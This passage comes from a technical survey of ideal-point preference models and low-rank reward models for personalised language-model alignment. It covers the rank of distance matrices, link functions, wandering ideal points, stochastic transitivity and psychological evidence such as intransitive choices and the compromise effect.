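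The third is that many people share few dimensions. Thorburn and colleagues calculated a lower bound on how often a group's rankings fail to fit if every person ranks the options at random. When the number of dimensions is small compared with the numbers of people and options, the rankings of almost every such group fail to fit. This limits what the model can represent in principle, but real people agree with each other far more than random rankings do, so it does not establish how many dimensions actual tastes need.

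Sharing an embedding also restricts predictions for new people. In the coffee example, once training has fixed the encoder, only an ideal point can be fitted for a third person. If that point is midway between the other two, the third person's scores are the averages of the other two people's scores (2, 1 and 3), plus a constant.

### Shared structure as matrix rank

The restriction that comes from sharing a space can be described by the rank of the table of squared distances, which has a row for each person and a column for each option. The rank of a table is the smallest number of multiplication tables that add up to it. A multiplication table assigns a number to each row and each column, and each entry is the product of its row and column numbers.

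The expanded squared distance is already a sum of multiplication tables. The term ‖u‖² depends only on the row and ‖x‖² only on the column, so each takes one table. The inner product takes one for each of the d coordinates, so the rank is at most d + 2. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues, 2015) proves this for distances within one set of points and applies the same expansion to distances between two sets, such as microphones and sound sources.

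The limit does not depend on the number of people or options. For 1,000 people and 1,000 options on a line, the table's rank is at most 3, whereas it would normally be 1,000 if the people's scores were unrelated. For distances within one set of points, *Completing the rank identity for Hadamard powers of Euclidean distance matrices* (2026) shows that the rank is below d + 2 exactly when all the points lie on a common sphere or hyperplane.

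We can drop ‖u‖² from the full table because it doesn't affect anyone's choices. The remaining table has rank at most d + 1. The penalty ‖x‖² is the same for everyone, so it cancels when we subtract one person's scores from another's. Apart from a constant, the difference is 2(u − u′) · x, where u′ is the second person's ideal point. This difference is always linear in x, even though each person's score may have a peak. For example, two coffee drinkers with ideals of 1.8 and 3 teaspoons have scores of 3.6x − x² and 6x − x², which differ by 2.4x.

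Rankings alone cannot establish the rank of the underlying score table, because tables of different rank can produce the same rankings. If 100 people and 100 options occupy the same 100 places on a line, the table of squared distances between people and options has rank 3 and the table of plain distances has rank 100, but each person's ordering of the options is the same in both.

### Low-rank reward models

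Some papers on reward models assume that the table of people's scores has low rank, without mentioning distance. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) writes this table as a product of two smaller ones, with B basis scores for each option and B weights for each person. A neural network computes the basis scores because nobody can list every possible answer to every prompt. A new person then needs only B weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) likewise represents each person's reward function as a weighted sum of shared base functions.

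An ideal-point model in d dimensions can be written as a linear score with d + 1 basis functions. These are the d coordinates and the squared length, which has the same weight for everyone. Conversely, adding one coordinate turns any bounded linear scores with B basis functions into squared distances in B + 1 dimensions. With a freely trained encoder, the two forms therefore differ by about one dimension.

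Restrictions on the weights can make a larger difference. In LoRe, each person's weights are zero or positive and add up to 1, so with a single basis function everyone has the same scores. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this on 60 simulated people who often had opposite preferences. With one basis function, LoRe predicted 51 per cent of choices, about the same as guessing. A version that allowed negative weights reached 89 per cent, and LoRe matched it with two basis functions. An ideal-point model needs only one dimension for opposite tastes, because it can place two people who have them at opposite ends of a line.

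Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71 per cent of choices in PRISM, a collection of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, compared with 65 per cent for PAL. This should not count as evidence against distance scores, because Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's published code formatted rejected answers as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and chosen answers as ordinary text. A model could therefore recognise the chosen answer without learning anything about preferences. When they corrected the error, LoRe's accuracy in their replication fell from about 98 per cent to 59 per cent.

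In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) trained PAL and LoRe on the same small language model. On PRISM, PAL predicted 60.8 per cent of choices and LoRe 60.0. On simulated people with very diverse preferences, both predicted 89.0 per cent. One would expect similar results from the algebra, but these figures support that only weakly, because a single reward model for everyone did about as well, with 60.1 and 90.4 per cent.

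Another experiment by Eldagla and colleagues bears more directly on ideal points. They kept a reward model's embedding of 4,096 numbers fixed and split each person's linear score into a part common to everyone and a personal part. On Community Alignment, another large dataset of individual choices, removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. An ideal-point model on that embedding would have a different common part, but its personal part would also be linear, so there is little reason to expect it to capture individual differences that their method missed. Their method did recover a strong artificial preference that they planted in the PRISM data, but it might have missed a weaker one.

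### Giving each person their own function

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025) drop the restriction to linear or distance scores. Each person has an unknown function of the options' features. This function may have several peaks, so it can represent someone who likes both iced and hot coffee. However, one person's choices reveal little about another's unless their functions have something in common. Fan and colleagues assume that the functions are smooth.

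If each person's score is a smooth function of an item's position x, the table of scores has approximately low rank. This is because a weighted sum of a limited number of standard functions, such as 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴, can approximate any smooth function on a limited range. If everyone's score is a sum of the same standard functions with personal weights, the rank of the table is at most the number of those functions. On a line, the ideal-point model uses only 1, x and x², with the weight on x² fixed at −1, so each person's score has one peak. A polynomial score with two peaks must include x⁴ or a higher power.

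The number of weights in a general polynomial grows quickly with the number of features. With ten features, an ideal point has 10 numbers per person, while a general quadratic function has 65 weights that affect choices and a general polynomial of degree four has 1,000. In the version of PRISM that Lee and colleagues used, each person in the training group supplied about nine comparisons. Fan and colleagues therefore estimate everyone's scores together, with a penalty that favours low rank.

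## How inconsistent answers are modelled

Someone who picks the coffee with two teaspoons of sugar today may pick the one with three tomorrow. People also contradict themselves within a single session by preferring A to B, B to C and then C to A. *A New Stochastic Multidimensional Unfolding Model* (DeSarbo, De Soete and Eliashberg, 1987) states that this often happens when people compare products. No ideal point can produce such a cycle, which is one reason to predict the probability of each choice, as the Bradley–Terry model does.

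### Link functions

If an option's score is minus its squared distance from the ideal point, and h is the link function, the probability that a person prefers x to y is

h(‖y − u‖² − ‖x − u‖²).

The difference in brackets is positive when x is nearer to the ideal point. Chen and colleagues, who use this form in PAL, require h to be strictly increasing, so that a larger difference always makes the nearer option more likely to be chosen. They also require h(z) to equal 1 − h(−z), so that the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to 1. Therefore h(0) is one half, and a person is equally likely to choose either of two options at the same distance from the ideal point.

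With the logistic link, h(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), this is the Bradley–Terry model. In 1972, Schönemann and Wang published a multidimensional model based on it.

The main alternative is the probit link, Φ(z), which is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. DeSarbo and colleagues derive it by assuming that each time a person judges an option, a normal random error with variance σ² is added to its squared distance, and the person chooses the option with the smaller total. The difference between two independent errors has standard deviation σ√2, so the probability of choosing x over y is Φ((‖y − u‖² − ‖x − u‖²) / σ√2). Each person can have their own σ, which is larger for people who answer less consistently.

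The choice between the probit and logistic links rarely matters much, because Φ(z) and the logistic function of 1.7z never differ by more than 0.01. Proportionally, though, they can differ greatly in the probability they give to very surprising answers. At z = 4, the further option has a probability of about 1 in 32,000 under the probit link and about 1 in 900 under the rescaled logistic link.

People sometimes press the wrong button, however much the options differ. The link 0.01 + 0.98/(1 + e^−z) allows for this by keeping the probability of either answer at 1 per cent or more. It still meets both of the conditions above.

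Link functions also give the space a unit, which rankings alone cannot do. With a fixed link, multiplying all the positions by ten changes the predicted choice probabilities, because every difference between squared distances becomes a hundred times larger. How often people choose the nearer option therefore shows how large those differences are compared with the errors.

### Distance or squared distance

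A model based on distance and one based on squared distance always predict the same option as the more likely choice, but the probabilities they predict can differ greatly. The table shows this for an ideal point at 0 and a logistic link.

| Options | Difference in distance | Probability of the nearer | Difference in squared distance | Probability of the nearer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |
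| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.95 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 0.73 | 21 | 0.999999999 |

If two options are at distances a and b from the ideal point, the difference between their squared distances is (b − a)(b + a). Squaring therefore multiplies the difference in distance by the sum of the distances, which is large when both options are far from the ideal point.

The choice of distance measure affects how consistently people are predicted to choose between two options they dislike. With plain distance, an extra teaspoon of sugar matters as much in a cup that is already far too sweet as in one that is nearly right. With squared distance, it matters more the further the cup is from the ideal, so people are predicted to be most consistent when choosing between two terrible cups. People may instead find two terrible cups about equally bad, which a model can represent by using the logarithm of the distance.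 The probability of choosing the nearer option is then b/(a + b), where a and b are the distances of the nearer and farther options from the ideal. This probability is 0.67 for distances of 1 and 2 but only 0.52 for distances of 10 and 11.

Rescaling does not remove the disagreement, because dividing the squared distances by 21 lowers the probability to 0.73 for the options at 10 and 11, but also to 0.51 for the options at 0 and 1.

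Squared distance is popular largely because the difference between two items' squared distances from the ideal point is linear in that point. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) treats this difference as the quantity underlying each answer, though the researcher sees only its sign.

The choice affects how much a slip influences the fitted model. Researchers usually fit these models by making the observed answers as probable as possible. This is equivalent to giving each answer a penalty, equal to minus the natural logarithm of its predicted probability, and minimising the total. If the person in the table once chooses the option at 11 over the one at 10, the penalty is 1.3 with plain distance and 21 with squared distance. An answer with a predicted probability of one half has a penalty of 0.69, so with squared distance this one slip counts as much as 30 such answers. Fitting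 may therefore move the ideal point a long way to reduce the penalty. The link that allows for people pressing the wrong button limits the penalty to 4.6.

### An ideal point that moves

The models so far keep the ideal point fixed and add error to the scores. Another possibility is that people judge distances accurately but want slightly different things at different times. De Soete, Carroll and DeSarbo proposed in *The wandering ideal point model* (1986) that a person's ideal point varies around an average according to a normal distribution. In each comparison, the person chooses the option nearer to their ideal point at that moment.

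Suppose someone's ideal amount of sugar varies, with a mean of two teaspoons and a standard deviation of one. A cup with three teaspoons is one teaspoon from the mean, and cups with four and with none are both two away. The person will choose three teaspoons over four unless their ideal at that moment is above 3.5, which is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. They will choose three over none unless their ideal is below 1.5, which is only half a standard deviation away. The probabilities of choosing three teaspoons are therefore 0.93 and 0.69, although the distances from the mean are the same in both comparisons.

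The cups with three and four teaspoons are both above the ideal, so if the ideal rises by 0.3, both become 0.3 nearer and the difference between their distances from it does not change. When the cups are on opposite sides of the ideal, the same rise brings one 0.3 nearer and takes the other 0.3 further away, which changes the difference by 0.6.

A link function on the difference in distances cannot reproduce this effect, because it uses only the two distances. Zinnes and Griggs's earlier model (1974) has random ideal points but cannot reproduce it either. Their model also varies the positions of the options, and it draws a separate random ideal point for each option. The movements therefore don't cancel when the options are on the same side, and the probability again depends only on the two average distances. The table compares the models, using a standard deviation of one teaspoon for the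 gap between ideal and option in Zinnes and Griggs's model.

| Model | Three teaspoons over four | Three teaspoons over none |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic link, distance | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logistic link, squared distance | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Zinnes and Griggs | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wandering ideal point | 0.93 | 0.69 |

In more dimensions, a person's answer changes when their ideal point crosses the bisecting hyperplane of the two options. If the ideal point varies equally in all directions with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of choosing the nearer option is Φ(t), where t is the distance from the average ideal point to that hyperplane. Carroll and De Soete, in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior*, give an equivalent formula, which simplifies to

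t = (‖y − u‖² − ‖x − u‖²) / (2‖x − y‖),

where u now stands for the average ideal point. The numerator is the familiar difference between squared distances. Dividing by the distance between the options makes dissimilar options harder to choose between. If two options are at distances 1 and 2 from u in directions at a right angle, for example, the probability is 0.75, which is between the values for the same side and for opposite sides.

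The model makes implausible predictions about nearly identical options. Nobody could taste the difference between a cup with 10 teaspoons and one with 10.01, but the model predicts that the coffee drinker will almost always choose the first, because their ideal would have to rise above 10.005 to reverse the choice. Coombs's own theory, as *Time and Consistency as Measures of Psychological Distance* describes it, avoids this problem by assuming that both the ideal point and the options vary, so the two cups would often change places in the person's perception.

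### Testing the effect of sides

Researchers have tested these predictions by looking at how choice probabilities fit together. Suppose that a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time. There are three conditions that the probability of choosing A over C might satisfy:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the smaller of the other two probabilities.
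- Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least the larger of them.

If the probability of choosing A over B is 0.6 and that of choosing B over C is 0.8, the probability of choosing A over C must be at least 0.5 under weak stochastic transitivity, 0.6 under moderate and 0.8 under strong.

Any model that applies a link function to a difference between scores implies strong transitivity. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A's lead over C is the sum of the other two leads, so it is at least as large as either. This is true of every reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula, however complicated the network that computes the scores.

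The wandering ideal point model implies only moderate transitivity. In the coffee example, the person chooses three teaspoons over four with probability 0.93, and four over none with probability 0.5. Strong transitivity would require them to choose three over none with probability at least 0.93, but the model gives 0.69.

If the options' positions vary as well, as Coombs assumed, his theory predicts where strong transitivity can fail. When three options are all well to one side of the ideal point, moving the ideal point changes its distance to each of them equally, so the answers depend only on the gaps between the options. These gaps add up, so strong transitivity holds. It can fail when the options are on both sides, because the ideal point's movements then make some comparisons less reliable than others.

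Coombs took up this idea in his 1958 paper *On the Use of Inconsistency of Preferences in Psychological Measurement*, using preferences among grey chips. These chips are suitable because they vary only from dark to light, and a person's favourite may be somewhere in the middle. Petrusic (1966), in *Latency, stochastic dominance, and laterality effects*, found that transitivity depended on which sides of a person's ideal point the options lay, as Coombs had predicted, both in how often people chose each option and in how long they took to decide.

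These results count against a simple model in which choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the two options' distances from the ideal, but they don't show that ideal points move. People may instead find it harder to compare things that are less alike, and options on opposite sides of an ideal are further apart than options at the same two distances on one side. If the ideal is two teaspoons, the cups with three and four teaspoons differ by one teaspoon, while the cups with three and none differ by three.

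There is good evidence that choices can violate strong transitivity even where no ideal point is involved. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and J. Edward Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates chose it 85 per cent of the time over the one with a similar shape, but only 67 per cent of the time over the one with a different shape. When they compared the two equal rectangles, they chose each equally often, so strong transitivity would have required the 67 per cent figure to be at least 85. Female túngara frogs also violated it when choosing between recorded mating calls. They preferred call B to call A in 63 per cent of trials and A to C in 84 per cent, but B to C in only 69 per cent, where strong transitivity would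 have required at least 84.

He and Natenzon study a general class of models in which the probability of choosing one option over another depends on the difference between their values divided by a distance between the options. They prove that choice probabilities among a finite set of options fit some model in this class exactly when they satisfy moderate transitivity. The class includes the wandering ideal point model, but also many models without an ideal point. Moderate transitivity is still restrictive. With five options, it excludes more than 16 in 17 of the smallest-to-largest orderings of the probabilities that weak transitivity allows.

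You can't tell from the probability for each pair whether a person's ideal point moves or the person has difficulty comparing unlike options, because the formula for t describes both equally well. A person whose ideal never moves, but whose errors grow in proportion to the distance between the options, would choose each option as often as someone whose ideal does move. The two explanations differ in how answers to different questions are correlated. If someone's ideal has moved towards less sugar this morning, all of this morning's answers should lean towards the less sweet cups.

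### Errors that repetition does not remove

If errors are random and independent, repeating the question and taking the majority answer reduces them. Someone who chooses the nearer option with probability 0.73 will do so in the majority of three answers with probability 0.82, and in the majority of 25 with probability 0.99.

People remember their earlier answers and tend to repeat them. Carroll and De Soete warn that this makes repeated answers about well-known options, such as political candidates, far from independent. Researchers therefore often ask many people once each and treat their answers as repeated answers from one person.

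Carroll and De Soete's example uses data of this kind, which David Rumelhart and James Greeno collected from 234 students. The students chose which of two celebrities they would rather interview for 15 minutes, for every pair among three politicians, three film stars and three athletes. Their choices violated strong transitivity. A two-dimensional wandering ideal point model described the choices better than a model with a single score for each celebrity, and it placed the politicians, film stars and athletes in separate parts of the plane. However, the students had different tastes, so the spread of ideal points may mostly reflect disagreement between them.

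DeSarbo and colleagues point out that the wandering model can estimate only one average ideal point unless each person gives repeated answers. Their own model, which assumes normal errors on squared distances, can estimate an ideal point for each person without repeated answers, but it implies strong transitivity.

Errors can also persist. On a day when the coffee drinker's ideal is 1.2 teaspoons, they will always choose the unsweetened cup over the one with three teaspoons, although across all days they choose it only 31 per cent of the time. Asking them the same question ten times that day gives ten identical answers, and a researcher who treats these as independent will be much too confident. *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor and ideal point models* calls ignoring such dependence "a serious model misspecification" that can lead to wrong conclusions.

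Other errors persist however long the researcher waits. Canal and colleagues note that an answer may contradict the model either because the person was inconsistent or because the model is wrong about them. The model with a single ideal temperature is wrong about the person in the earlier example who likes iced and hot coffee but not lukewarm. Suppose this person also always prefers iced to hot. If a researcher asks about each pair equally often and fits the model with a logistic link, the best fit has an ideal temperature far below freezing. It gives a probability of 0.68 for iced over lukewarm, 0.82 for iced over hot and 0.68 for lukewarm over hot, even though the person always prefers hot to lukewarm.

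The fitted model makes this perfectly consistent person look erratic and mispredicts whether they prefer hot or lukewarm coffee. Asking each question a thousand times would not change these numbers. To improve the prediction, the researcher has to change the model or its features.

Asking the same questions twice can show whether answers that contradict the fitted model are random errors or signs that the model is wrong. Suppose that 20 of a person's answers to 100 questions contradict the model. If every answer has an independent 20 per cent chance of being wrong, the two rounds should agree on about 68 questions, since both answers are right with probability 0.64 and both wrong with probability 0.04. If the model is wrong about 20 of the pairs and the person always answers consistently, the two rounds will agree on all 100. The second round has to come late enough that the person has forgotten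 the first, preferably on a different day.

A person's answers can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) observe that such violations of transitivity pose little problem for standard economic models if they come only from noisy decisions. But if someone reliably gives these answers, no ideal point, embedding or link function of the kinds described here will fit, because these models all put the options in a single order. An algorithm that repeats each question until it is confident in the answer would become confident in all three answers and find no ideal point that satisfies them.

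## Whether people judge options by distance from an ideal

A reliable cycle is only one of the ways in which people's judgements can depart from the ideal-point model. The model makes four assumptions about how people judge:

- For each feature, a person has a best amount.
- Too much of a feature is as bad as too little, and features trade off against each other in the same way for every option.
- The differences people perceive between things behave like distances between points.
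- A person's ideal, and the weight they give to each feature, stay the same from one comparison to the next.

### A best amount

The main alternative to an ideal-point model is what psychologists call a dominance model, in which more of an attribute is always better or always worse. The appropriate model depends partly on the question people are asked. *Comparisons vs. Preferences* gives the example of cups of coffee that differ in sugar. Nearly everyone should pick the cup with more sugar when asked which of two is sweeter, but which one they prefer depends on each person's ideal. Similarly, raters who say which of two chatbot answers is more accurate are judging an attribute where more is better, while raters who say which they prefer may also care about length, and an answer can be too long or too short.

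In *Two logit models for external analysis of preferences*, Cooper and Nakanishi (1983) devised a statistical test to choose between a linear model and an ideal-point model. Each feature x contributes bx + cx² to an option's score. The score is linear in x if c is zero, and peaks at the ideal amount, x = −b/(2c), if c is negative. The test is whether adding the squared terms improves the model's fit to people's choices by more than chance would.

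They tried it on two older datasets. In one, 143 male employees compared nine plans that offered different amounts of extra salary, holiday and retirement contributions. The linear model accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in the log-odds of choosing one plan over another, and the ideal-point model for 88 per cent. The improvement was not statistically significant, as one would expect if people want more of all three, but the test statistic was 3.0 when about 3.1 was needed, and there were only 27 pairs.

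The other dataset came from tastings of canned green beans with four levels of salt and four of sugar, numbered 1 to 4. Twenty-five people judged each pair of the 16 samples in each order. The linear model accounted for 24 per cent of the variation and the ideal-point model for 40 per cent, a highly significant improvement. The estimated ideal was 3.2 for salt and 2.1 for sugar, both within the range tasted. Cooper and Nakanishi had expected both results, so the examples are better evidence that the test works than that either pattern is common. They mention that Mark Davison compared earlier versions of the two models and seldom found that the ideal-point version predicted significantly better.

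Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, write that the ideal-point model has outperformed other models of preference in empirical tests. The marketing studies reviewed in Cooper (1983), *A Review of Multidimensional Scaling in Marketing Research*, had more mixed results. In a study of cigarettes, David Klahr used each person's favourite brand as a stand-in for their ideal. For five of the ten participants, preference was significantly correlated with closeness to that brand. Another study found that some people wanted a car whose image resembled their self-image and others did not. In a study of company shares, a linear model was adequate for one group of investors. The other group preferred shares closer to an ideal level on one dimension and further from a worst level on the other.

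Cooper and Nakanishi's model can represent the second group because c can be negative for one feature and positive for another. They consider this flexibility an advantage, but acknowledge that it makes the word "distance" awkward, since the squared distance can then be negative.

Psychologists have made similar comparisons between dominance and ideal-point models using personality questionnaires, in which people say whether a statement describes them. In a dominance model, the tidier someone is, the more likely they are to agree with a statement that expresses tidiness. But if the statement is "My desk is about as tidy as most people's", very tidy and very untidy people should both disagree. An ideal-point model can represent this, because the probability of agreeing depends on how close the person's tidiness is to the level the statement describes.

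Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2006), in *Item Responding in Personality Assessment*, fitted two ideal-point models and two dominance models to answers to the Sixteen Personality Factor Questionnaire. The ideal-point models fitted as well as the dominance models or better. The researchers say this is because an ideal-point model can produce a steadily rising curve but does not have to. A better fit may therefore reflect this flexibility, so it is only weak evidence that people compare each statement with an ideal.

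Later results depended heavily on the statements used. *Scaling Response Processes on Personality Items Using Unfolding and Dominance Models* reports on 866 adolescents who answered a Dutch questionnaire designed for a dominance model. Agreement rose steadily with the trait for most statements but peaked for some. Among 704 adolescents who answered an orderliness scale designed for ideal-point models, agreement rose with the trait for some statements, fell for some and peaked for others. According to *Developing Ideal Intermediate Personality Items for the Ideal Point Model* (2015), scales with moderate statements fitted an ideal-point model but not a dominance model.

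Drasgow, Chernyshenko and Stark (2010), in *75 years After Likert*, argue that ideal-point methods are better for assessing personality. Broadfoot (2008), in *Comparing the Dominance Approach to the Ideal-Point Approach*, is more cautious, because these methods may measure people inaccurately when the statements do not produce meaningful peaks. This evidence about preference is indirect, since people filling in a personality questionnaire compare each statement with what they are like, not with what they want.

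### Excess, shortfall and trade-offs

People who have an ideal amount of something may not dislike too much and too little equally. In an extreme case, a coffee drinker whose ideal is one teaspoon of sugar would rather have seven than none. Food scientists often ask people whether a product has too little of something, too much, or about the right amount, and then calculate separately how much a shortfall and an excess reduce liking.

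A Mahalanobis distance, which weights and combines the features, does not solve this problem, because it still gives the same distance to two options that differ from the ideal by the same amount in opposite directions. One remedy is to weight the two directions differently. For example, if the ideal is one teaspoon and a missing teaspoon counts as much as seven extra ones, the cups with 0, 1, 3 and 7 teaspoons are at distances 7, 0, 2 and 6, which gives the drinker's ranking. With several features, however, the boundary between ideal points that favour one option and those that favour the other may then no longer be flat.

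Another remedy is to estimate a separate curve for each feature without assuming its shape. Wierenga, in *Multi-Dimensional Preference Analysis*, describes this as the most flexible of three nested models, followed by the ideal-point model and then the linear model. It requires more data because, with ten features at five levels each, a researcher has to estimate 40 values per person, compared with ten coordinates for an ideal point.

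Adding up separate curves still leaves out interactions between features. Xu and Davenport give the example of a shoe buyer whose preferred material may change if the price is $200 instead of $50. With Euclidean distance, the best material is the same at every price, so they use a Mahalanobis distance, which allows it to vary.

For example, suppose someone's ideal coffee has two teaspoons of sugar and 30 millilitres of milk. Let s be the number of teaspoons above that ideal and k the amount of milk above it, in units of 10 millilitres. If the squared distance is s² + k², the best amount of milk is always 30 millilitres. If it is s² + k² + sk, the best amount is 20 millilitres in a cup with four teaspoons of sugar and 40 in a cup with none. But because M is the same everywhere, each extra teaspoon with the second formula lowers the best amount of milk by 5 millilitres, however sweet the coffee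 already is.

People also differ in how much each feature matters to them. Srinivasan and Shocker, in *Linear Programming Techniques for Multidimensional Analysis of Preferences*, therefore estimate weights for each person along with the ideal point. But weights can't represent every rule. Wierenga describes a car buyer who insists on at least five seats, more than 100 horsepower and a top speed above 150, and rejects any car that fails one of these requirements, however well it does on the others. In an ideal-point model, improving one feature enough can always offset a small enough failure on another, unless the first is already ideal.

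Wierenga adds that people may use one rule to draw up a shortlist and another to choose from it, and may switch rules under time pressure. A model can predict what people choose even if it misdescribes how they decide. Wierenga's example is a study by Bernardo and Blin, who predicted purchases reasonably well by treating each consumer as if they were solving a linear programming problem.

### Whether perceived similarity behaves like distance

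The distance from x to y is the same as the distance from y to x, and going from x to z by way of y is never shorter than going directly (the triangle inequality). In *Features of Similarity* (1977), Amos Tversky questioned whether people's perception of similarity has either property. Of 69 people, 66 thought it more natural to say that North Korea is similar to China than that China is similar to North Korea. Other participants rated two countries as more similar when the less prominent one came first. His example against the triangle inequality was that Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location and Cuba was similar to the Soviet Union in politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union had little in common.

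Neither finding directly contradicts the ideal-point model. The model compares options with the ideal in only one direction, so it does not matter whether similarity differs in the other. It also uses no distances between options. Even with many people, the triangle inequality alone does not rule out any set of rankings. We can put each person at distance 1 from their favourite option, 2 from their least favourite and somewhere in between from the rest. Distances between 1 and 2 satisfy the triangle inequality because any two sides of a triangle add up to at least 2 and the third is at most 2. The restrictions on rankings come from using Euclidean distance in few dimensions.

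The findings do cause problems when a researcher uses similarity judgements to place the options, one of the sources Jamieson and Nowak suggest for the embedding. Asking about each pair in both directions and averaging the answers removes the asymmetry. Violations of the triangle inequality are harder to deal with because no arrangement of points can reproduce them.

Tversky and Itamar Gati found a more troublesome pattern in *Similarity, Separability, and the Triangle Inequality* (1982). They used objects that vary on two attributes that people perceive separately. Suppose four such objects are at (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (2, 0), so that (1, 1) is halfway between (0, 0) and (2, 2), and (2, 0) is at a corner. If perceived differences were distances in this plane, the two steps from (0, 0) to (2, 2) through the corner could not both be shorter than the two steps through the middle. Tversky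 and Gati found that people's judgements often violated this rule, because objects that matched exactly on one attribute seemed especially similar.

If exact matches count extra in preferences as well, a model with a single fixed ideal point will make wrong predictions. One cup might have exactly the right amount of sugar but 20 millilitres too much milk, while another has one teaspoon too much sugar and 10 millilitres too much milk. With milk in units of 10 millilitres, their squared distances from the ideal are 4 and 2, so the model predicts the person will choose the second cup. Adding the square roots of the differences instead of their squares gives about 1.4 and 2, which favours the first cup.

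### Intransitive choices

The green-bean study gives reason to doubt that the ideal stays fixed. Tasters tended to prefer the sample they tried first, and the estimated ideal for salt was 3.05 in one presentation order and 3.78 in the other. What people want also depends on the occasion. Paul Green and Vithala Rao, who collected the breakfast rankings in Busing's example, had people rank the items for six occasions. Cooper reports that the importance of features such as sweetness changed with the occasion.

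When a single ideal point doesn't fit a person's choices, a model can use several. In *A Multiple Ideal Point Model*, Sudhir, Lee and Steckel propose this for households, whose purchases may reflect several people's tastes, different uses or a desire for variety. If the researcher knows the occasion for each choice, a model with a separate ideal point for each occasion still ranks options consistently within that occasion.

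Some choices seem to have no consistent ordering even on a single occasion. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky offered people pairs of these five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the shaded part of a disc. Tversky expected them to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, so that they would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. But he expected them to prefer e to a, because the difference in probability between those two is too large to ignore. He selected eight of the 18 students in a preliminary session and showed them every pair 20 times.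 Most of the eight tended to choose as he expected. Their choices form a cycle, so no fixed ideal point can reproduce them.

Later researchers disputed how strong Tversky's evidence was. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed it in 1985 and found a statistically significant violation of transitivity for only one of the eight students. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober ran a new experiment with similar gambles. They concluded that nearly all of their participants' choices were consistent with an ordering that varies from moment to moment but is always transitive. An ideal point that moves also produces this kind of ordering, because it ranks the options transitively wherever it is. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, however, used response times to separate noise from preference and concluded that a minority of the cycles in their data were genuine. Tversky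 chose his students and gambles because they were likely to produce cycles, so his results can't show how common cycles are in everyday choices.

Amanda Bower and Laura Balzano proposed an explanation for genuine cycles in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020). They suggest that people compare two options using only the features that stand out for that pair, for instance those on which the two differ most. Their model uses linear scores, but the idea also works with distances. Suppose that three coffees differ from someone's ideal by these amounts:

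| | Sweetness | Strength | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Coffee B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Coffee C | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A and B differ most in sweetness, so the person compares them on sweetness and chooses A. They compare B and C on strength and choose B, then compare C and A on temperature and choose C. These choices form a cycle even though the person's ideal stays the same. If the person used all three features every time, each option's squared distance from the ideal would be 5, and the person would be indifferent among them.

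This rule does not explain Tversky's gambles. The gap between a and e is four times the gap between a and b in both probability and prize, so whichever feature stands out for one pair stands out for all. The model can produce his cycle only if people ignore differences below some threshold.

When attention depends on the pair, an option no longer has a single score that accounts for every choice. Bower and Balzano still obtain one ranking by estimating each feature's weight from the comparisons and applying all the weights to every option. They tested the model on comparisons of shoes and on judgements of how compact American voting districts are, and found that it predicted well. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, list Bower and Balzano's model among several attempts to overcome the Bradley–Terry model's inability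 to represent intransitive preferences.

### The effect of other options

People's preference between two options can also depend on what else is available. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander (2017), in *Comparison-Based Choices*, illustrate this with the compromise effect. Offered a mediocre product for $10, a good one for $15 and an excellent one for $20, people tend to choose the good one. Offered the good one, the excellent one and an outstanding one for $25, they are more likely to choose the excellent one. No fixed ordering of the products can account for a person who makes both choices, because they prefer the good product to the excellent one in the first set and the reverse in the second.

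Groups can show the effect too, even if their members have different tastes. In an experiment that Itamar Simonson and Tversky published in 1992, people split evenly between a $170 camera and a better one for $240. When they could also choose a $470 camera, 22 per cent chose the cheapest, 57 per cent the middle one and 21 per cent the most expensive.

If everyone had an ideal point on a line from cheap and basic to expensive and advanced, those who preferred the cheapest camera to the middle one would also prefer it to the most expensive one, which is further away in the same direction. Adding the most expensive camera should therefore have drawn buyers only from the middle one, and the cheapest should have kept its 50 per cent.

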